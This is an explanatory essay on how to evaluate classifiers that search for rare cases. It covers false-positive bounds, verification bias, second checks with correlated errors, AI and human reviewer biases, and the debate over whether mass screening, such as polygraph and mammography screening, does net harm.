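The ensemble has a slightly higher F1 score on the balanced set, but at 1% prevalence the single detector is clearly better for anyone who has to check the flags. The single detector also had higher precision at 50% prevalence, though the gap was only five percentage points and easy to overlook.

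The 57% figure is much less certain than it looks because it is based on seven wrong flags. Seven in 1,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.4% for the false-positive rate, so precision at 1% prevalence could be anywhere from about 39% to 76%.

The test set also had a flaw that no confidence interval would reflect. The real and generated face images had been compressed differently, so a program could have told them apart from the file headers alone. On a second set of 80 screenshots, none of the detectors did measurably better than guessing.

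### How many examples does a low error rate need?

If a classifier raises no false flags on n clean examples, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below roughly 3/n. A classifier with a false-positive rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of raising no false flags on n clean examples, and that chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n.

| False-positive rate to rule out | Clean examples needed, with no false flag |
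|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 50 billion | 150 billion |

A single false flag raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test would need more than half as many examples again.

Small benchmarks can't show that a classifier's false-positive rate is low enough for populations where positives are rare. HALLMARK's main test set has about 510 genuine references. If a checker caught every fabricated reference and flagged none of the genuine ones, the result would show only that its false-positive rate was probably below 0.6%. Its precision could then be as low as about 78% where 2% of references are fabricated, and about 15% where 0.1% are.

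The examples must also be independent. Three million messages from 1,000 people are much weaker evidence than three million from different people, because whatever causes an error on one of a person's messages will probably cause errors on others. The last row of the table is the rate claimed for PhotoDNA, the tool that matches known abuse images. If that rate applies to each comparison, checking a million photos against 150,000 hashes would supply the 150 billion comparisons, but they wouldn't be independent because they would reuse the same million photos.

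Clean examples are fairly easy to collect, since almost everything in a sparse pool is a non-case. An operator can run the classifier on three million items from the real pool without acting on the results, and have people check only the flags, because an item without a flag can't be a false positive. If there are 40 flags and 38 are wrong, the false-positive rate is about 1 in 79,000.

Recall is harder to measure because measuring it requires true cases. If a classifier catches all of 30 test cases, then by the same rule its recall is probably above 90%. If it catches 90 of 100, its recall is probably between 82% and 95%. But at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, finding 100 true cases by random sampling would mean labelling about a million items.

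### Auditing flags after launch

Test results also go out of date when the model or its instructions change. On the same HALLMARK references, Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September, apparently because the hosted model had changed. Rewording the instructions changed some models' false-positive rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. An operator therefore has to keep measuring performance in the pool being searched, where the kinds of cases and non-cases may also differ from those in the test.

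Precision is fairly easy to measure after launch: the operator has people check a random sample of flags. If about half are correct, 400 checks are enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points, however large the pool is. At the agency's precision, a sample of 400 would contain about four correct flags, and the interval would run from roughly 0.3% to 2.5%. That interval is wide relative to the estimate, but it is enough to show that most flags are wrong. After widening a pool, the operator should sample the new group's flags separately, because the old group's correct flags could otherwise hide low precision among the new ones.

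To measure recall, investigators have to look for missed cases among the items the classifier did not flag. In the agency's pool, there are ten missed cases among 989,911 unflagged people. Suppose investigators check 10,000 of these people at random and find no missed cases, the most likely outcome. By the rule of three, up to about 297 missed cases could remain. The classifier caught 90, so the audit would show only that its recall is above 23%. To show that recall is above 80%, investigators would have to check about 132,000 people and find no missed cases.

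Weighted sampling, which Pinterest uses to estimate prevalence, makes better use of the same effort by concentrating on people who scored just below the threshold. Suppose eight of the ten missed cases are among the 10,000 highest-scoring people without a flag. Checking half of that group would find about four. Each would count as two because only half the group was checked, giving an estimate of about eight, which is correct.

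This doesn't help with missed cases that have low scores. If investigators spend their other 5,000 checks on the remaining 980,000 people and find nothing, there could still be nearly 600 missed cases among them. If they find one, it counts as 196 and dominates the estimate. Pinterest's weighted sampling works well partly because its risk scores are informative and partly because it reviews new posts every day. If a classifier can't detect a whole kind of case, its scores can't direct the sampling toward those cases.

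Operators can also plant known cases in the pool and count how many the classifier catches. This measures recall directly, but only for cases like the ones they thought of planting.

### When people check only the flags

Many organisations never review the items their classifier doesn't flag. Their records therefore contain no missed cases, and measured recall is 100% whatever the true recall.

Medical researchers call a milder form of this problem differential verification bias. A patient with a suspicious scan gets a biopsy, while a patient with a clear scan waits to see whether cancer appears. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) models a screening test with a true recall of 86%. If only 10% of the people the test clears get a definite diagnosis, its recall appears to be 98%.

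They also cite a breast-screening trial in which both screening tests and the usual year of follow-up missed 81 of 335 cancers. The researchers learned of these only because they had planned further follow-up. Without it, a test that found half of the 335 cancers would have appeared to find two thirds.

The bias in specificity is negligible when true cases are rare, because healthy people far outnumber the few missed cases. Precision isn't affected either, if people check every flag. An organisation that checks only flagged cases can therefore know its classifier's precision well without knowing anything about its recall.

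Records that depend on an old classifier's flags can make a better classifier look worse. Suppose a bank tests a new fraud model on last year's transactions, and staff investigated only those that the old model flagged. If the new model flags a fraud that the old one missed, the records list that transaction as legitimate, so the test counts a correct flag as a false positive. Training on these records also teaches the new model to miss the kinds of fraud that the old one missed. To avoid this, the bank would have to investigate some transactions that neither model flagged and some that only the new one flagged.

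### What should an evaluation report?

Someone deciding whether to run a classifier on a large pool needs at least the following:

- what the search pool is, how the testers sampled it, and what counts as a true case
- recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, with confidence intervals
- the plausible range of prevalence in the pool
- correct flags, wrong flags and missed cases per million items scanned, across that range
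- marginal precision for each group that a widening would add
- how many items without a flag anyone checked, and how they chose them

The definition of a true case can change the ranking of classifiers. In HALLMARK, the best checker depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counts as fabricated.

The table gives the counts for the agency's classifier, assuming its developers tested it on 100 true cases and 10,000 non-cases. The brackets show the lowest and highest precision compatible with the 95% intervals for the two error rates.

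| Prevalence | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Missed cases per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% (41–54%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% (6–10%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 10 | 0.9% (0.7–1.2%) |

Uncertainty about prevalence affects the decision far more here than uncertainty about the error rates, so an evaluation that reports precise error rates but not prevalence leaves out the most important number.

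Existing guidance covers parts of the list. STARD, a checklist for studies of medical tests, includes the four-outcome table and confidence intervals. The gullet competition followed Metrics Reloaded, guidance for medical image analysis, in reporting both areas and precision at 90% recall. Its organisers added a realistic prevalence and gave each score as the median over 1,000 resampled test sets, with a 95% interval. *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial rather than a formal standard, recommends reporting the counts of all four outcomes at the threshold people will actually use.

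Outside medicine, the requirements are looser. The EU's Digital Services Act sets no formula for its accuracy indicators, so a platform can comply with a figure that doesn't reveal its classifier's precision. None of these documents requires or recommends that an operator who widens a search report results for the added group separately.

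## When can a second check restore precision?

An operator can check flagged items again before acting on them, and true cases are much more common among those items than in the original population. The agency in the first section scanned a million people, 100 of them true cases, and flagged 10,089, including 90 of the true cases. Prevalence rose from 0.01% in the whole population to 0.9% in the flagged group.

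Suppose the agency puts the flagged group through a second check with the same error rates as the first (90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate), then puts anyone it also flags through a third. The table assumes that the checks make mistakes independently, so a person misclassified by one check is no more likely to be misclassified by the next.

| | People checked | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | True cases missed so far |
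|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Second check | 10,089 | 81 | 100 | 45% | 19 |
| Third check | 181 | 73 | 1 | 99% | 27 |

Each flag multiplies the odds that a person is a true case by 90, so two flags multiply them by 8,100, from 1:9,999 to about 0.8:1. The second check covers only 1% of the people, so the agency can spend far more on each of them. However, adding a check lowers recall, because each one misses a tenth of the true cases that reach it.

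The National Research Council calls this serial testing and describes the usual medical version, in which a cheap test with a lenient threshold comes before a more accurate test that is expensive or invasive. The alternative is parallel testing, where a flag from any one test is enough. If the agency ran two such checks on all one million people and acted on a flag from either, it would find 99 true cases but also wrongly flag about 19,900 other people, a precision of 0.5%.

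### When both checks make the same mistake

Independence is a strong assumption because the people whom the first check wrongly flags tend to look most like true cases. Whatever made them look suspicious may also lead the second check to flag them. If the second check repeats half of the wrong flags, about 5,000 innocent people remain flagged. It clears all but 50 of the others, which leaves 5,050 wrong flags and a precision of 1.6%.

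| Share of wrong flags that fool both checks | Wrong flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 45% |
| 1% | 199 | 29% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 7% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 1.6% |

Adding more checks with the same weakness wouldn't help much. If 10% of the wrong flags pass every check, about 1,000 innocent people will always remain flagged, and precision can't rise above about 8%.

The relevant false-positive rate for the second check is therefore its rate among innocent people the first check flagged, not its rate in the general population. In the 10% row, the second check wrongly flags 11% of the innocent people who reach it, even if its rate in the general population is only 1%. The agency can measure the relevant rate by running the second check on people the first check is known to have flagged wrongly.

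Two checks are more likely to err independently if they use different information. The National Research Council uses polygraph scoring to show how easily people can lose that independence. If several examiners score the same chart separately, averaging their scores cancels out their individual quirks. If each examiner sees the earlier scores first, they will agree more often, but the final decision will probably be less accurate. And if they all follow the same faulty scoring instructions, averaging won't remove the errors those instructions cause.

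### AI models as second reviewers

A second AI model is a cheap reviewer, but different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer. This happened substantially more often when the models were individually accurate, or came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. An operator who pairs the two best models available may therefore get less independence than expected. (The measure can't be put directly into the table above, because a yes-or-no flag has only one possible wrong answer.)

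*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined whether different kinds of AI make different mistakes by comparing language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster type of AI judge, at grading material against a written marking scheme. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev, even at high effort. A decision model from another company also shared errors with them on six of seven sets of material graded on an ordered scale. Using one kind of judge to check the other brought only small gains.

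The paper's results can't show why. The models may have learned similar patterns in training, or they may all apply the marking scheme more literally than the human graders did. Some of the "errors" may also be cases where the graders disagreed with each other. The results are a good reason to doubt the first row of the agency's table when both reviewers are AI models reading the same text, but they don't give a figure for the table, because grading isn't a search for rare cases.

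### Reviewers who rarely find anything

Human reviewers have a different weakness. They often miss things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners watch. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people in the study missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists have since found this low-prevalence effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

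The agency's flagged group has almost the same prevalence as Wolfe's sparse displays. If the agency's reviewers' miss rate rose in the same way, they would find 63 of the 90 true cases instead of 84.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search where 40–60% of displays contained a target with one where 1–30% did. When targets were rarer, people needed more evidence before they reported one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. They missed more targets but usually raised fewer false alarms, as happens when an operator raises a classifier's threshold. The low-prevalence effect therefore harms recall and may even help precision, so an organisation that checks only flagged items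 can easily overlook it.

The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data. The shift was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work. However, professionals did no better than novices, and few experiments tested prevalence below 1%, where many real searches take place.

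Reviewers who get no feedback can instead become more inclined to flag cases. In some classification tasks, people widen their idea of a category as examples of it become rarer. Caruso and colleagues say this effect hasn't appeared reliably in visual search, but a moderator who judges borderline threats and never learns the outcomes is doing something closer to classification.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was mixing short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the ordinary work. This also increased false alarms.

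*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a similar method. The researchers asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered through the task, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. But the benefit depended on how closely the targets in the added displays resembled the real ones. Airports already insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to train and monitor screeners, and this might also help screeners notice real weapons, at least the familiar kinds.

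Becker and colleagues also describe an experiment that resembles two-stage flagging. An earlier team had removed the low-prevalence effect by asking people which item looked most like the target, a question they could answer even when no target was present. When other researchers added a second step, asking people whether the item they had picked was actually a target, the effect returned at that step. Moving the decision to a later stage doesn't prevent the effect if most of the cases that reach that stage are still innocent.

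### Ignoring the machine and obeying it

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop taking alarms seriously after too many false ones. Axelsson feared that security officers would develop it. At the agency, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so a supervisor who measured only accuracy would not notice the problem.

Sending reviewers fewer alerts can limit alert fatigue. On a computer network, investigating every alarm costs too much and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait after an alarm before acting. In simulations, a simple version of this policy did better than common alternatives, such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting can help because more signals may arrive, but a harmless habit that triggers one alarm may well trigger the next.

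Deference to the machine, also called automation bias, does the opposite damage by letting wrong flags through. Suppose the agency's reviewer accepts half of the flags because the computer raised them, and judges the other half independently and well. The reviewer then repeats the first check's mistakes in the accepted half. About 5,050 wrong flags survive, the same number as when half of all wrong flags come from errors that both checks share.

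A machine's answer can sway people's own judgment. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes a study in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person while the screen displayed a made-up algorithm's answer. The answer was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and undecided for the rest. People did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore it. The paper also found that time pressure makes people rely on the machine more, and reviewers with a long queue of flags are usually short of time.

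*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) used the real output of a face recognition system to help people judge pairs of faces, only 10% of which were mismatches. No participant got every pair right, although the system did. People were equally accurate whether they saw the system's similarity score or only its yes-or-no decision, but those who saw only the decision leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

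The order of search results can sway an expert. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, a 2025 paper that reports a similar bias with faces, describes a test in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before examiners saw them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was in the position where the computer's best match normally appears.

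Telling reviewers to distrust the software isn't the answer either. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people misjudge 10–30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces in standard tests, while many modern face recognition systems are more than 99.9% accurate. In earlier work, the same researchers found that people working with such a system did worse than the system alone, because they overturned correct decisions and missed real errors. Reviewers add little by looking at the same two photographs. They can add evidence the software never had by asking for identification or finding out where the suspect was that day.

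### The argument that mass screening does net harm

Some critics think that no second check can make certain searches worthwhile. Vera Wilde, the polygraph critic who compared Chat Control to screening for spies, develops an argument from Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the National Research Council's polygraph study. In *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?*, she argues that mass screening will inevitably do net harm under conditions of "rarity, uncertainty, and secondary screening harms". When true cases are rare, wrong flags far outnumber correct ones. If nobody can establish which are which, and trying to find out hurts people, the search damages what it was meant to protect. She thinks better technology can't change this, because reducing one kind of error increases the other.

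*The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) applies the base-rate part of this argument to iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector for travellers. It adds that lie-detection studies often test too few people to support their accuracy claims, and that many assume a person who lies is guilty of something.

Most flags can be right even when the target is rare, as the Met's face searches and the matching of known abuse images show. With weak tests such as the polygraph, however, rarity is enough to make most flags wrong. Over the range the National Research Council examined, prevalence affected the number of false positives per liar caught more than either the threshold or the test's accuracy did.

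Whether anyone can verify a flag varies even more. Polygraph screening is close to the worst case. The council found no more accurate test to use as a second stage, and it understood that further investigation at the Department of Energy almost always cleared flagged employees unless they confessed. That might mean nearly all the flags were wrong, or that the investigations couldn't identify a careful spy.

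In medicine, a second check can only partly restore precision, because a biopsy can confirm a tumour but can't show whether it would ever have done harm. Wilde cites a Danish study of mammography before and after clinics began using AI. The share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that often never spreads, rose from 15% to 20%. Some of the apparent gain in recall may therefore be overdiagnosis.

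Suppose each true case that the agency finds is worth $10,000 and each wrongful sanction does $1,000 of harm. With an independent second check, the 81 finds are worth $810,000 and the 100 wrongful sanctions do $100,000 of harm, for a net benefit of $710,000. The search is therefore worthwhile only if the second check does less than about $71 of harm, on average, to each of the 9,999 innocent people who go through it. A text message is well below that limit, but a hostile interrogation far exceeds it. If the second check instead wrongly confirms half of the false flags, the wrongful sanctions alone do about $5 million of harm, and the search does net harm even if the check itself does none.

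Follow-up was painful for officers at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). A commission on FBI security, quoted by the National Research Council, reported that the CIA once had "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases". These officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years.

Another objection is that searchers can choose which findings to follow up. *Should People Avoid Whole-Body Screening Info?* (2026) asks why a person who has a full-body scan can't commit to investigating only the most obviously dangerous findings. That would remove much of the harm if the worst-looking findings are strong evidence of disease and patients and doctors can ignore the rest. The second condition may be harder to meet, because a doctor who ignores a small shadow that turns out to be cancer will have to explain that decision.

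### Can better models escape the trade-off?

Wilde discusses two studies that seem to contradict her. In one, from 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested an algorithm on past bail decisions in New York City. By her account, it could have cut released defendants' crime by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% without more crime.

Michael Ribers and Hannes Ullrich studied Danish doctors who had to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for a suspected urinary infection before the laboratory result arrived about three days later. In their simulation, an algorithm made some of the decisions and left cases of intermediate difficulty to the doctors. Unnecessary prescriptions fell by about 15–20%, while the number of bacterial infections treated stayed the same.

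These results are mathematically possible because a classifier that extracts more information can reduce both kinds of error, while a fixed classifier can reduce one only by increasing the other. The National Research Council said the same about more accurate tests in 2003, and Wilde accepts that software can find signal in data that people overlook. Her claim that better technology can't change the outcome is therefore too strong, since a large enough improvement can change it.

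When cases are rare, a second check has to remove a very large share of false positives to restore precision. If the agency's classifier wrongly flagged 42% fewer people, the same proportion by which the bail algorithm could have reduced jailing, its precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.5%. Also, defendants at bail hearings and patients who see a doctor with symptoms are already narrow groups in which the problem is fairly common.

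The bail result is harder to check than the antibiotic result. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, so the bail result depends on statistical assumptions. In the antibiotic study, Danish laboratory tests showed which patients had infections. That result is still a simulation, though, and in practice doctors might defer to the algorithm or ignore it.

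In a Danish simulation of breast screening, using AI alone would have raised false positives several-fold. When the AI instead decided only the clearest normal and suspicious cases and two radiologists read the rest, false positives fell by 25% and the radiologists' workload by 63%. This is some of the best evidence that people and software can correct each other's errors, although it comes from past records.

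Wilde herself revises the argument in *Multiverse Policy Analysis, Pha*. She thinks a screening programme can have effects in four ways: it sorts people into flagged and unflagged, deters offenders or teaches them to evade detection, prompts people to volunteer information, and diverts money from other work. A polygraph programme might therefore improve security even if its flags are nearly worthless. She says that Fienberg's analysis missed this possibility and is obsolete.

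The council did consider deterrence and confessions, so that criticism is unfair. It found little scientific evidence on deterrence and declined to put a figure on either benefit. It also described the drawback that officials tended to treat anyone who passed as cleared, even though a spy such as the FBI's Robert Hanssen could probably have passed several tests over 15 years.

What survives is a narrower argument that applies to some searches and not others.

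| | True cases rare? | Can follow-up settle the matter? | Harm of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph screening for spies | Yes | Seldom, without a confession | Suspended careers |
| Mammography | Yes | Partly | Anxiety, biopsies, some needless treatment |
| Card payments | Yes | Usually, by asking the customer | A short delay |
| Suspected urinary infections | No | Yes, within days | Slight |

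The argument against polygraph screening is strong, but it applies only weakly to card-fraud checks. Whether it holds for mammography depends on how many deaths screening prevents, which precision does not measure. Wilde is also right to demand better evidence before screening whole populations, because people with no symptoms have more to lose from a mistaken search than people who sought help.

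### Narrowing the pool and other remedies

An operator can also raise prevalence before the first scan, as doctors do when they test only patients with symptoms. The National Research Council compares one polygraph test in two settings. When the test is used on criminal suspects who are already 50% likely to be guilty, 81% of the people it flags are lying, compared with 0.4% when it is used on employees, one in 1,000 of whom is lying.

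Suppose the agency has tips or records that point to 50,000 people, including 60 of the 100 true cases. The table compares scanning only that group with other remedies. It assumes that all the evidence is independent and appeals clear 60% of wrongly flagged people and none of the true cases.

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on everyone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
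| One check on everyone, then appeals | 90 | 4,000 | 2.2% |
| One check on the narrowed pool | 54 | 499 | 10% |
| Two checks on everyone | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two checks on the narrowed pool | 49 | 5 | 91% |

Narrowing the pool works like any other check, with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Doing it first spares 950,000 people from being scanned, which matters to critics who object to the scanning itself, but it misses the 40 true cases outside the group. Precision also improves less if the classifier already uses the records the agency used to pick the 50,000, because the same evidence then counts twice.

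To restore precision, the operator has to narrow the search to people who are more likely to be real positives, not just those who would do the most damage if they were. The commission on FBI security recommended polygraph tests only for staff who could do the most damage. The National Research Council replied that this would reduce the number of false positives but not the chance that any one positive was false. That is right if people with access to the best secrets are no more likely than their colleagues to be spies, but if foreign governments concentrate on recruiting them, precision would also rise.

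An agency can make the second check a rule by requiring independent evidence before it acts. Energy Department regulations forbid punishing an employee solely because of a polygraph result, and the council recommended using such results only as a trigger for further investigation. But the council found no written standard at any agency for weighing a polygraph result against other evidence. Without one, an investigator can treat a vague suspicion as confirmation of the flag, even though the flag caused the suspicion.

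Matching the sanction to the precision makes each wrong flag less harmful but doesn't change the number of wrong flags. At 0.9% precision, the agency might let an analyst read a file. At 45%, it could reasonably ask the person a question, but an arrest would still be hard to defend. This remedy needs no second test, so it is available even where nobody can verify a flag. However, mild measures tend to accumulate, and extra questions at every airport for ten years amount to more than a mild sanction.

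A quick appeal lets the flagged person, who often knows most about the case, provide evidence. The family that HMRC thought had emigrated could prove it was still in Britain. But as the table shows, appeals leave precision very low when the original flags were nearly all wrong. Appeals also don't help people who never see the notice or can't produce the documents in time, and they come after the harm has begun, unless the operator asks for an explanation before it acts.
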